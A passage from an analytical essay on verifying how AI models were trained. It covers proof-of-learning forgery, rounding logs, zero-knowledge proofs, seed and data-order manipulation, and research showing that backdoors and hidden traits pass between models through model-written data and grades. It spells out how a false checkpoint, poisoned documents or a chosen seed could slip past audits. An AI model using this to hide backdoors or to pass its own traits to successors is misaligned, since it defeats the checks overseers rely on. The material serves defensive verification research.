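> 1 − C(*n* − *k*, *m*) / C(*n*, *m*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Xia and colleagues work this out for 200 steps, of which the auditor checks ten. The chance is 41 percent if ten steps are false, 23 percent if five are, and only 5 percent if one is. For a 95 percent chance, the auditor would have to check 51 steps if ten were false, but 190 if only one was.

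Random checks are therefore good at catching a company that skips a tenth of the work to save money, but poor at catching an attacker who needs to cheat only once. Suppose a developer trains honestly up to checkpoint 150, saves the weights of a different, backdoored model as checkpoint 151, and trains honestly from there. Only the segment from 150 to 151 would fail a check, because every other segment correctly continues from the checkpoint before it.

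The attacker could also slip extra documents into one segment. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' largest experiment came to 420,000 tokens, and most single steps of OPEN-1B's training used 4.7 million. (Souly and colleagues mixed their documents through the whole run. A backdoor learned in one burst might fade during later training.)

### Matches within a tolerance

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced this kind of check mainly to settle disputes over ownership. If somebody steals a model, the owner can show a record of training it, which the thief doesn't have. The record is not a mathematical proof, despite the paper's title.

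Ordinary training is nondeterministic, so the checker accepts a segment if

> *d*(*W*′, *W*) ≤ *δ*,

where *W* is the saved checkpoint, *W*′ is the checker's own result, *d* is the distance between them and *δ* is the tolerance. The tolerance has to be larger than the differences between honest repetitions, but much smaller than the distance between two unrelated models. For ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, repeating a single step gave an error of about 0.1 percent of that distance. Repeating the whole run gave an error of 95.5 percent, so a tolerance is useful only for short segments.

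The checker repeats the segments in which the weights changed most, because a false jump between two models is usually large. In one test, a forger did a new run, using little compute, and joined its start to the weights of a stolen model. Only one of 78,000 steps was false, so a checker who picked 200 at random would have had a 1 in 390 chance of finding it. Checking the largest change in each of the 200 passes through the data also took 200 steps, and it caught the false one.

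In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed that this method was less secure than it first seemed, by forging records that passed the check with much less computation than real training. One of the two basic weaknesses they describe is that a check within a tolerance can't distinguish a real training step from a false one if the two end close enough together, so a forger can build a record out of such false steps. The checker can shorten the segments and reduce the tolerance, but not below the level of the noise in honest training, and nobody has an exact model of that noise.

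The other weakness is that the checker examines only part of the run. A forger who knows that the checker will look at the largest changes can make sure those are genuine. Jia and colleagues had already noticed this and suggested adding some random checks. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove such a scheme secure without a better theory of how neural networks learn. In particular, nobody knows whether having the final weights makes it easier to invent a plausible series of training steps that leads to them.

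A tolerance also makes it harder to establish which data the developer used. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how a forger can replace some training examples in the record with others that change the weights in almost the same way.

*Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) says that nobody had yet fixed the forgery problem in schemes based on retraining. It proposes an alternative in which the checker works backwards from the recorded checkpoints to invent data that would move the weights along the same path, then trains new models on that data and tests their accuracy. Real records should lead to better data than forged ones. This may help to identify a model's owner, but an owner who planted a backdoor would have a real record too.

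### Testing what a model has just read

A model thief wants a false training record that takes less computation to produce than training the model, but someone hiding a backdoor may be willing to use more. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) aim to catch anyone who misreports the training data, even if they use as much computation as is practical.

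Their main test relies on the fact that a language model is unusually good at predicting a document just after training on it. They measure this by subtracting the model's loss on the document from its average loss on documents it has never seen. This difference jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the document, then slowly falls. If the developer invented a checkpoint or took it from another run, the jump will be missing or in the wrong place.

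The checker only has to run the model on a small sample of documents, not train it. Testing 1 percent of the data in every segment takes about 1.3 percent as much computation as the original training. The checker can then repeat any segment that looks suspicious, again accepting results that match within a tolerance. Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights and also tested published models with up to a billion weights, in which the effect was clearer. The tests exposed a record made from two different runs, checkpoints made by averaging two models, and segments that left out some of the stated data.

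But the checker can't test for documents they don't know about. Choi and colleagues added either 50 percent more web text or 5 percent computer code to one segment, and the memory test didn't detect it. The additions made the weights change more than usual, and repeating the segment revealed them. Each segment had about 490 million tokens, so 250 poisoned documents would have made up less than a tenth of a percent of it. The researchers acknowledge their method can't yet detect backdoors inserted with a few documents. It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because it requires the data to exist before training starts.

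The method is therefore useful for checking broad claims, such as whether a developer trained on a large collection of computer code. To detect a few extra documents, the checker needs an exact match. Donaghy and colleagues give this as a reason for making OPEN-1B repeatable bit for bit.

### Sharing rounding decisions

If both sides can get identical weights, the tolerance can be zero, and a single extra document in a checked segment will normally cause a mismatch. But different chips round numbers differently, which can change the weights. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) addresses this by having the trainer record how some numbers were rounded.

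The trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds the output of each layer to 32 bits. Differences between chips start in the last few digits, so rounding usually removes them. Rounding fails to do this when a number is very close to halfway between two possible results. Suppose the trainer and the auditor are rounding to whole numbers, and the trainer's chip gets 2.49 while the auditor's gets 2.51. The trainer rounds to 2 and the auditor to 3. If the trainer records "down", the auditor can round down too, and both get 2.

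The trainer shouldn't record every rounding decision. If the trainer gets 2.01 and the auditor gets 1.99, both would normally round to 2, but an auditor who followed the trainer in rounding down would get 1. The trainer records "up" or "down" only when a number is close to the halfway point, and otherwise records "ignore". Five of these three-way entries fit in a byte, because 3⁵ is 243 and a byte has 256 values.

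The weights matched exactly across three types of Nvidia GPU, both for ResNet-50, which has 23 million weights, and for fine-tuning a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. Storage was a bigger problem, because the compressed log for ResNet-50 took more than 90 megabytes per step, or over 7 terabytes for the full run, although the auditor needed only about 25 of the recorded decisions at each step.

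*Hawkeye* (2026) instead reproduces the GPU's own rounding. Xia and colleagues report that it can repeat an Nvidia GPU's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. If somebody extended this to a complete training step, the trainer could keep using fast, ordinary software and leave the extra work to the checker.

### Settling a dispute

In Srivastava and colleagues' scheme, the auditor repeats the whole training run. If the auditor's final weights differ from the trainer's, a judge has to decide who is right without repeating the whole run.

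The trainer and the auditor each arrange the hashes of their checkpoints in a tree. They hash neighbouring pairs together, then hash those results in pairs, until one hash covers the whole run. If the top hashes differ, they compare the two hashes below, follow the first one that differs, and repeat this until they reach a checkpoint. With 1,000 checkpoints, they need about ten rounds to find the first checkpoint on which they disagree. The judge then repeats only the training segment that leads to that checkpoint. An auditor must therefore dispute a specific segment, and a trainer who refuses to reveal a hash fails the audit.

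*Verde* narrows the dispute further, from a training step to a single operation in it, such as one matrix multiplication. A client gives the same job to several trainers, and if their results differ, a referee repeats only the disputed operation. A referee with little computing power can do this, but every trainer must use RepOps or similar software.

Both schemes need only one honest participant who has done the work. As with independent rebuilders, this fails if all the participants use the same compromised data centre. In practice, *Verde* also requires somebody to pay several trainers to do the same work.

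OPEN-1B, the successor to *Verde*, divides the work among volunteers instead. Its run had 80,957 steps. To repeat a step, a volunteer does the work of all 48 GPUs in turn on a single machine and adds up the results in the original order. A typical step took the cluster 28 seconds, so one GPU of the same type would need roughly 22 minutes per step and between three and four years for the whole run. A thousand such GPUs could finish in two days. Volunteers' own computers would be slower, and because Donaghy and colleagues published full checkpoints only every 100 steps, checking a step in between means starting from the previous checkpoint.

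Somebody also has to coordinate the volunteers. If they picked steps at random, they would need about 370,000 checks to have a 99 percent chance of checking any particular step. A shared list would be more efficient, but users would then have to trust the volunteers' reports or ask several people to check each step.

RepOps, which Donaghy and colleagues describe as proprietary, also has a trusting-trust problem. A backdoor in it could give the trainer and every auditor the same wrong weights, even on chips from different makers.

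### Choosing steps more cleverly

Exact checks of fine-tuning already work on larger models. Xia and colleagues repeated 2,100 steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They used LoRA, which makes fine-tuning less resource-intensive by training a small set of extra weights and leaving the original ones unchanged.

They also tried to improve on purely random checks. Their auditor more often checks steps where the reported loss changed abruptly or the weights moved unusually far. In tests on a model with 7 billion weights, this method put 9 of 15 steps with a false learning rate (*η* in the update rule) in the closely watched group, but only 1 of 15 skipped updates.

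In two tests with false learning rates, the auditor needed 49 and 67 percent less time than with purely random checks to have a 90 percent chance of picking a false step. When none of the skipped updates was in the watched group, the audit took 38 percent longer. The researchers set the number of checks using their knowledge of which steps were false, which a real auditor wouldn't have. The company under audit also writes the reports, so an attacker who knows the rule can try to make a false step look ordinary. I expect this kind of selection to be better at finding careless cheating than a deliberate backdoor.

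### Proofs without repetition

A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer show that a computation is correct without revealing the data or weights, and without anyone repeating it. The trainer writes the computation as equations between whole numbers and commits to every intermediate value. The values become the coefficients or points of polynomials (expressions such as 3*x*² + 2*x* + 1), and the checker tests the equations at a random value of *x*.

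One random test can be enough because two different polynomials of degree 1,000 agree at no more than 1,000 values of *x*. If the checker picks *x* at random from 2⁶¹ values, a false equation has less than a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of passing. The test will therefore almost certainly catch a single false training step among thousands of correct ones, while an auditor who repeats a random sample of steps can miss it. The checker needs sound cryptography and a correct description of the training program, but not an honest auditor.

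The difficulty is how long the proof takes to make. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a proof designed for networks with millions of weights, which combines the work for different layers and training steps instead of handling them in order. Kaizen (2024) proves the training of a simplified version of the image network VGG-11, with 10 million weights. Srivastava and colleagues report that Kaizen takes 22 minutes to prove one training step with 16 images, compared with 6 seconds for their own method. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives Kaizen's time as about 15 minutes. Even at that speed, Kaizen would take more than a month to prove one pass through a standard set of 50,000 images.

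Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every training step of a large language model, so they have the trainer prove the finished model's loss on texts chosen by an auditor. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the texts. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking took less than half a second.

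This is a good way to verify a performance claim when the weights are secret, but it doesn't show how the trainer produced them. A backdoored model would have a normal loss on any text without the trigger. The newest proofs of training itself cover only fine-tuning. Xia and colleagues mention two, VeriLoRA and VFT, both for LoRA.

A proof of training can show that the weights came from a particular secret data set, but it doesn't let outsiders search that data set for poisoned documents. This is like proving that a binary matches source code that nobody is allowed to read. The proof would be more useful if a trusted auditor could inspect the data, or if the trainer published them later.

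The table compares the main methods. A chip that signs a record of its own work is another alternative to repetition.

| Method | What it relies on | Largest model tested | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning, Jia and colleagues | A tolerance that separates noise from tampering | ResNet-50, about 23 million weights | Storing checkpoints and repeating some segments |
| Proof-of-training-data, Choi and colleagues | Models briefly remember what they have just read | 1 billion weights | 1.3 percent of training, plus any repeated segments |
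| Rounding logs, Srivastava and colleagues | One honest auditor | 117 million weights | Training takes 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, plus large logs |
| Reproducible operators, Donaghy and colleagues | Honest checks of every step | 1.61 billion weights | Training takes about 5 times as long |
| Sealed records, Xia and colleagues | Deterministic software and unpredictable checks | 14 billion weights, fine-tuning only | Recording the run and repeating some steps |
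| Zero-knowledge proof, Kaizen | Sound cryptography | 10 million weights | 15 to 22 minutes per step |

### Who chooses the random seed?

Even if every step matches exactly, the developer may have chosen the random seed or the order of the data to get a particular result. For example, a model might have a single weight that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each number it reads. If it reads 0 and then 10, the weight stays at 0 and then moves to 5. If the same program reads the same numbers in the opposite order, the weight moves to 5 and then back to 2.5.

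An attacker can exploit this in real training. Choi and colleagues cite a 2021 result on reordering attacks, which push the weights in a chosen direction by rearranging existing training examples. Reviewers would find nothing wrong with the examples themselves, and anyone who repeated the run in the same order would get the manipulated model.

Srivastava's rounding logs leave the trainer a smaller choice of the same kind. A trainer who knows which chip the auditor will use can find the few numbers that the two chips would round differently and choose the direction for each. With 20 such numbers, there are about a million possible models. Srivastava and colleagues point out that the trainer can't use this to insert an arbitrary backdoor, because all these models come from the agreed data and program. They also found that rounding affected their models much less than data order did.

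A developer has much less freedom if a published program has to derive the order from a random seed, because they can only try different seeds and check the results, not design an order. OPEN-1B used the seed 42 for everything, as microgpt did. Since 42 is an old programmers' joke, it is unlikely that anyone searched for it, but an unfamiliar seed would be more suspicious.

Choi and colleagues calculate the seed from the data:

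> seed = H(H(*d*₁), H(*d*₂), …, H(*d*ₐ), *r*),

where H is a hash function, *d*₁ to *d*ₐ are the training examples, and *r* is a 32-bit number that the developer chooses. Changing one character in one example gives a completely different order. An attacker therefore can't first see the order and then write examples to suit it, because the new examples would change the order again.

The number *r* lets honest developers run the same experiment with several seeds, but it also gives an attacker about 4.3 billion orders to choose from. Computing an order takes much less compute than training a model. The chance that three particular documents all fall in the last thousandth of the run is one in a billion, so the attacker can expect to find about four values of *r* that put them there. Getting 250 documents there would be hopeless. The attacker can also go beyond 4.3 billion tries, since adding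 a harmless document to the data gives a new set of orders.

Public randomness removes this choice. A public beacon is a service that publishes unpredictable random numbers at regular times. Xia and colleagues' design uses one called drand to choose which steps to audit. The company seals its records first, and the auditor combines the next number from the beacon with a hash of those records. Neither side can then steer the selection, unless too many of the beacon's operators collude. (Their prototype used the auditor's own random numbers instead.)

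A developer could choose the training seed in the same way. They would publish a hash of the data, program and settings, name a future beacon number, and calculate the seed from the hash and the number once the number appeared. This would also block the backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues hid in specially chosen random numbers, if the program generated all its random numbers from that seed.

Developers could still cheat by publishing hashes of a thousand slightly different data sets, waiting for the beacon number, and using whichever data set gave the best order. They could also abandon a run they didn't like and start again with a new hash. To prevent both, developers would have to register every planned run in a public log before the beacon number appeared, and explain any they didn't finish.

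## Hidden traits passed from one model to the next

A training run may depend on older models even if somebody has checked every step. Developers often start from an earlier model's weights, train on text that earlier models wrote, and use earlier models to select data, grade answers and write training code. These models have much the same role as the old compiler in Thompson's attack. Experiments show that models can also pass on hidden traits, though less reliably than the compiler did.

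### How earlier models help to make new ones

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) note in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that language models increasingly write the training data, design the filters and judge the results, work that people used to do. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), on a model with 550 billion weights, lists synthetic (model-written) data sets on law, facts and moral scenarios. NVIDIA also released the model that graded answers during reinforcement learning. The grader's name suggests that it shares a base with the model it graded.

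Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. By May 2026, its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged, up from a few percent in early 2025, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. Some of this work involves the training stack. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an engineer turning to Claude after an update caused tens of thousands of training jobs to fail.

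METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in a report commissioned by Anthropic that the company's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It attributed 80 percent of the speed-up to AI help with code. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that METR described this as substantially uncertain and that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence. These figures don't measure how much of the code is used to train models.

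Malka and colleagues found that a build tool can pass on a backdoor if building the tool requires a prebuilt copy of it, that copy changes the new copy, and the new copy later does the same job. An earlier model always meets the first condition because it exists before the new model. The table applies the other two conditions.

| What the earlier model supplies | Does it change the new model? | When does the new model do the same job? |
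|---|---|---|
| Its weights | Yes, the new model starts as a copy | When developers build another model from it |
| Training text | Yes, in every training step that uses the text | When it writes text for its successor |
| Filtering or grades | Yes, by deciding which texts or answers count | When it filters or grades for its successor |
| Training code | Yes, and harmfully if it adds something unwanted to the code | When it writes its successor's training code |

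A trait can pass from one model to the next when these conditions are met, but it won't necessarily do so. Thompson's compiler also contained instructions for copying the backdoor, but none of the experiments below involves a model that copies its traits on purpose.

### Owls in the numbers

The best evidence concerns training text. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" model's output although the output has nothing to do with the trait. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment as follows:

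1. They gave the teacher a standing instruction that it loved a certain animal, such as the panda, and thought about it all the time.
2. They had it continue 30,000 short sequences of random numbers.
3. They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format, and kept 10,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tuned the student, a fresh copy of the same model, on these numbers without the instruction.
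5. They asked the student for its favourite animal, and compared its answers with those of a control student trained on numbers from a model without the instruction.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model. Computer code and written reasoning also transmitted traits, which included harmful attitudes as well as favourite animals. OpenAI no longer offers fine-tuning of the two GPT models, so later studies have used open models.

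The effect appeared again in the repetition, but inconsistently. When the trait was a preference for Donald Trump, the Qwen student named him in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with 0.06 percent for the control. But students trained on numbers from teachers that preferred elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name those animals. Ministral, another model, showed almost no effect.

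This is a more extreme case of the problem with reviewing training data. In Betley and colleagues' study of insecure code, a reviewer could object to the code, but here one person could read all 10,000 examples and find only numbers. Given one sequence from a teacher with the trait and one from the control, a simple statistical classifier would have correctly picked the sequence from the teacher with the trait about 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

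How strongly a student model picks up its teacher's traits depends heavily on the training method. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned students on 25,800 sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats. A student whose weights could all change named the cat 3 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for one trained with the smallest version of LoRA, which trains only a few extra weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) had concluded that the effect depends on LoRA, but Feng and colleagues found that fine-tuning all the weights also produces it, given far more data. They also found that penalties that keep a student close to its original weights made the effect stronger.

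### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain how this can happen. It applies when the teacher and student start from the same weights and the student takes one small step towards imitating the teacher. According to the summary in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), that step can't move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the loss that gave the teacher its trait, whatever data the student uses.

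A model with two weights shows why. Its output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and the strength of its trait is *w*₁ + 2*w*₂. Teacher and student both start at (0, 0). Training moves the teacher to (1, 2), which gives it a trait strength of 5. The student now trains on an unrelated input, (3, −1), for which the teacher's output is 3 − 2 = 1 and the student's is 0. With a step size of 0.1, the student's weights change by

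> 0.1 × (1 − 0) × (3, −1) = (0.3, −0.1).

The second weight has moved the wrong way, but the trait strength has still risen from 0 to 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. In this model, the rise for any input is the step size times the square of the teacher's output, and a square is never negative. A large network behaves nearly the same way if the steps are small enough.

The argument fails if the student starts with different weights. If it starts at (2, 0), its output for the same input is 6. Its weights then change by 0.1 × (1 − 6) × (3, −1) = (−1.5, 0.5), and its trait strength falls from 2 to 1.5.

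The theorem covers only one step of training, and real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested longer training in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. They used small networks with ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. They trained the teacher on digits, then trained the student to match only the teacher's spare outputs on pictures of random noise. Although the student never trained on digits, it recognised 55 percent of them on average, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

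The updates that imitated the teacher also improved digit recognition very slightly on about 78 percent of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed that improvement from each step, the student's accuracy fell to 10 percent, although the student matched the spare outputs as well as before.

### Backdoors, filters and grades

A backdoor is more complex than a favourite animal because it needs both a behaviour and a trigger. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models to answer in French if the prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. The students trained only on number sequences, which contained no names or French. They answered in French for 23.5 percent of prompts with women's names, compared with 95.5 percent for the teachers, and never for prompts with men's names.

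In this experiment, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next number, which are more informative than the numbers alone. Developers often train small models on a larger model's probabilities. A student trained on the numbers alone needed 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000, and it reached 17 percent at one point but ended at 8.5 percent. Dubiński and colleagues describe their results as an existence proof because the tasks were artificial.

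This experiment is the closest to Thompson's attack, because someone could publish and review all the numbers without exposing the backdoor. But Thompson's clean source produced a complete backdoor every time, while these student models acquired about a quarter of the backdoor. That might be enough for an attacker who can try the trigger repeatedly.

A model can also pass on a trait by selecting text it didn't write. Feng and colleagues describe a method that starts with existing pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The selecting model calculates how strongly it favours the preferred answer, first with an instruction that gives it a trait and then without. The method keeps the pairs where the instruction makes the most difference. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports using a small model to pick 25,000 of 740,000 pairs with this method.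 Student models trained on those pairs became more sycophantic or more misaligned, depending on the instruction.

Grades carry much less information than text, but they can still pass on a trait. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a judge model with a favourite animal choose between lists of numbers written by a student model without that bias. Training the student on these choices shifted its preference towards the judge's favourite animal, and training it on the reversed choices shifted its preference away. In some cases a second round strengthened the effect.

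Their judge's choices depended on the difference between its scores with and without the bias, which isolates the hidden preference. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, used the judge's full score as the reward, as developers normally would. They found small but reliable shifts in 17 of 48 settings. A fairly typical shift changed the odds between two animals' names by about 7 percent.

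Training code is the channel most like a compiler. A model could write a training program that adds poisoned examples to its successor's data. But people can review the code, and repeating the run with the reviewed code would produce different weights if the original run had used other code. Review is the weak point because engineers now merge several times as much code as before.

### A different base model as the independent compiler

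In Cloud and colleagues' tests, training Qwen on numbers from GPT-4.1 did not pass on GPT-4.1's trait. This suggested that a second family of models could serve the purpose of Wheeler's independent compiler. A developer could use one family to write the data and train a model from another, so that a hidden trait would not carry over. A checker could also train students from both families on the same data and investigate if only one showed a preference for owls.

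Even if the finding is right, the comparison with Thompson's attack is imperfect. His compiler source was clean whichever compiler translated it, but the same list of numbers can be harmless to one model and harmful to another, so nobody can certify the list as clean without knowing which model will train on it.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes an explanation for the finding, which is that a preference shifts a model's internal activity in a direction partly specific to that model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) goes further and argues that teacher and student must start from the same initial weights for a trait to pass between them.

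In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this with small research models, including versions of Pythia that differ only in their initial weights or the order of their training data. They trained thousands of student models on number sequences and counted those that favoured the teacher's favourite animal more strongly than any control student did.

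| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, which have different designs | 14% | 2.5 points |

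The gains are percentage points in the probability of naming the animal. Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared start, but is much stronger with one. Most of these models had only 160 million weights. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required so much training that the student became worse at ordinary language.

Other experiments with numbers and grades had similar results. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between base models. Dubiński and colleagues improved a Qwen student's ability to count letters by training it on unrelated answers from a Qwen teacher, but a student from NVIDIA's Nemotron family did not measurably improve when trained on the same kind of data. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different family.

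The protection is much weaker when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for ordinary text. Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the 30, a teacher from a different base had more effect than one from the student's own base. Much of the effect came from the probabilities of animal names, which the teacher supplied even though no animals appeared in the text. When they left these names out of the training in one test between different models, they found almost no transfer.

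Ordinary writing can also pass a preference from one model family to another. Feng and colleagues discuss experiments in which a teacher answered everyday questions, a filter removed every answer that referred to the teacher's favourite country or religion, and students from other families still acquired the preference. Later studies found that the answers contained subtle traces of the preference, which people and other models could often detect. The 25,000 selected pairs also affected students from other families.

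So an independent base model protects well against signals in random-looking numbers but poorly against signals in ordinary text, which is what developers mostly train on. Comparing student models from two families is also less conclusive than comparing compilers bit for bit, because the checker has to know which difference to look for.

Scrambling the data is another possible defence. Cloud and colleagues found that shuffling the numbers greatly weakened the effect in a GPT-4.1 model. But Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that appeared equally often, and this kept 40 to 92 percent of the effect in Pythia and 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. A developer would have to test the method on the models involved.

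### Ten generations

Thompson's compiler could copy its backdoor indefinitely, and Vo and colleagues looked for similar copying in models. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls, had each write number sequences, and trained a fresh copy on the numbers. That copy then wrote the numbers for the next one, and so on for ten generations.

The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. Their first students did so in 55.6 percent of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1 percent. Untrained Qwen never did in 300 answers. The decline slowed considerably after the first generation. If every generation had lost the same proportion as the first, the tenth would have mentioned owls in only about 0.3 percent of answers. The experiment was too short to show whether the trait would eventually disappear.

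These chains were not typical. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three because an unusually large share of the teacher's answers passed the filter. Among eight teachers trained in the same way with different random seeds, the share ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 percent. One teacher wrote mostly words instead of numbers, leaving its student little to train on, and the trait disappeared from its line of models.

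A model can also carry a trait that doesn't show in its answers. When Vo and colleagues removed Qwen's default instruction, the tenth-generation models mentioned owls in none of 180 answers, but their internal activity still differed from ordinary Qwen's in the same direction as the teachers' did. Adding this difference to ordinary Qwen's activity made it mention owls in up to 19 percent of its answers. Nobody has tested whether a model that shows no sign of the trait can still pass it on.

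Better tests may help catch hidden traits. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that identified the hidden trait of nearly every student model from its weights alone. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a way to detect and block the transfer of such traits without making the student worse at its task. Both papers tested their methods on traits that researchers had planted.

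Unlike a copied backdoor, a trait can also grow stronger as it passes between models. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) trained each model on its predecessor's writing, which openly showed traits such as superstition or contempt for people. When each round restarted from the original model, the traits mostly held steady or faded. Only 12 of 270 trials with free-form documents showed clear growth. But traits grew reliably when each round continued from the previous model's weights and trained the model to prefer its predecessor's answers.

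A developer could pass on a trait unintentionally, without knowing that the model had it, whereas Thompson had to write his backdoor. For example, a model that had picked up hostile views by accident, as in the insecure-code experiment, might write the training data for its successor. Investigators would then have no intruder to find, although no attacker would be trying to make the trait survive either.

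### Ancestry records and clean starts

Software developers can avoid relying on a corrupt earlier compiler by starting from a bootstrap seed small enough to read. Model developers can easily do something similar for the initial weights by using random numbers from a public source, but this is much harder to do for the training data.

A less demanding approach is to record a model's ancestry. The record would list the models that supplied the model's initial weights, wrote or filtered its data, graded its answers or wrote its training code, along with the ancestors of each of those models. If one of them turned out to have a backdoor, developers could find and test its descendants. They could also see whether a teacher and student shared a base model.

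Some developers already keep part of such a record. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists the data sets used to train the model and their sizes. Five synthetic sets of code-related text from NVIDIA account for about 3.5 percent of the tokens. A full record would also name the models that wrote these sets, and the models behind those. This takes little work if developers write it down at the time, but the record can't cover web pages whose authors didn't disclose using AI.

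The stricter approach is to use no output from earlier models. Developers could train only on text from before language models were in common use, and have people do the filtering and grading. Pythia comes close, because its developers trained it on the Pile, a text collection from 2020.

A model trained this way would know nothing about later events, discoveries or programming tools. Roe and colleagues note that newer text increasingly includes AI writing. Developers have no dependable way to remove all of it, and it also appears in data that nobody labels synthetic. For example, NVIDIA's latest code collection contains 173 billion tokens gathered up to September 2025 from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Many of them were using AI assistants by then.

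Deliberately avoiding synthetic data also has drawbacks. When NVIDIA added its synthetic legal texts to a smaller model's training, the model's average score on a set of legal tests rose from 64.6 to 74.7. A developer who refused such data would have to give up the improvement or pay lawyers to write the texts. The industry is moving toward more synthetic data, and *It's All Training* (2026) presents a recipe in which all the training data are synthetic.

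As a compromise, developers could copy the way Guix builds a compiler. They would train a small model on old text, use it to filter or write data for a larger one, and so on. Every ancestor would then be known, and others could repeat the chain if each run were reproducible. But unlike the source code in the Guix chain, the data at each step would be too large for anyone to review fully, and any of the models might develop a new trait during training and pass it on.

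## Converting, signing and attesting finished weights

Users rarely run the exact file that training produces. The weights first pass through several more programs, often run by people who had no part in the training. Any of these programs could add a backdoor, as Thompson's compiler did. But most of them need far less computation than training, so outsiders can repeat the work and compare hashes, as they do with ordinary software.

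### From checkpoint to service

An open model typically goes through some or all of these steps:

1. A conversion program copies the weights into a file format that other software can read, and may round them to 16 bits.
2. The developer merges weights, either by adding the extra weights from LoRA fine-tuning to the original ones or by averaging several models.
3. A quantizer stores each weight in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. This shrinks a model with 7 billion weights from 14 gigabytes to about 4, which fits on an ordinary laptop.
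4. A compiler translates the network into instructions for a particular chip and rearranges the arithmetic to make it faster.

Rounding can also vary between machines during quantization, but the differences don't grow as they do in training. A typical quantizer handles each small block of weights separately, so a difference in one block doesn't spread to the others.

### Repeating a quantization

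*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) tested whether outsiders can exactly repeat quantization to GGUF, a popular format for running models on one's own computer. The quantizer gives each block of weights a scale, then stores each weight as a whole number of steps on that scale. With a scale of 0.1, the weights 0.31, −0.12 and 0.07 become 3, −1 and 1, and the model later uses 0.3, −0.1 and 0.1. The quantizer searches for the scale with the smallest total error. It can also count some errors more heavily than others by using an importance matrix, a file of statistics collected while the model processes sample text.

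One test used a small Qwen3.5 model that the publisher bartowski had quantized to roughly 4 bits. The model's page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, listed the quantizer version, and bartowski had also published the unquantized weights and the importance matrix. Liu and Tsai ran the quantizer on these files and compared hashes of each of the model's 335 tensors (tables of weights).

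| What the checkers used | Matches on a PC processor | Matches on an Apple processor |
|---|---|---|
| The published information and standard settings | 260 | 140 |
| The same, plus bartowski's choice of precision for each tensor | 335 | 193 |
| The same, with fused arithmetic switched off | 335 | 335 |

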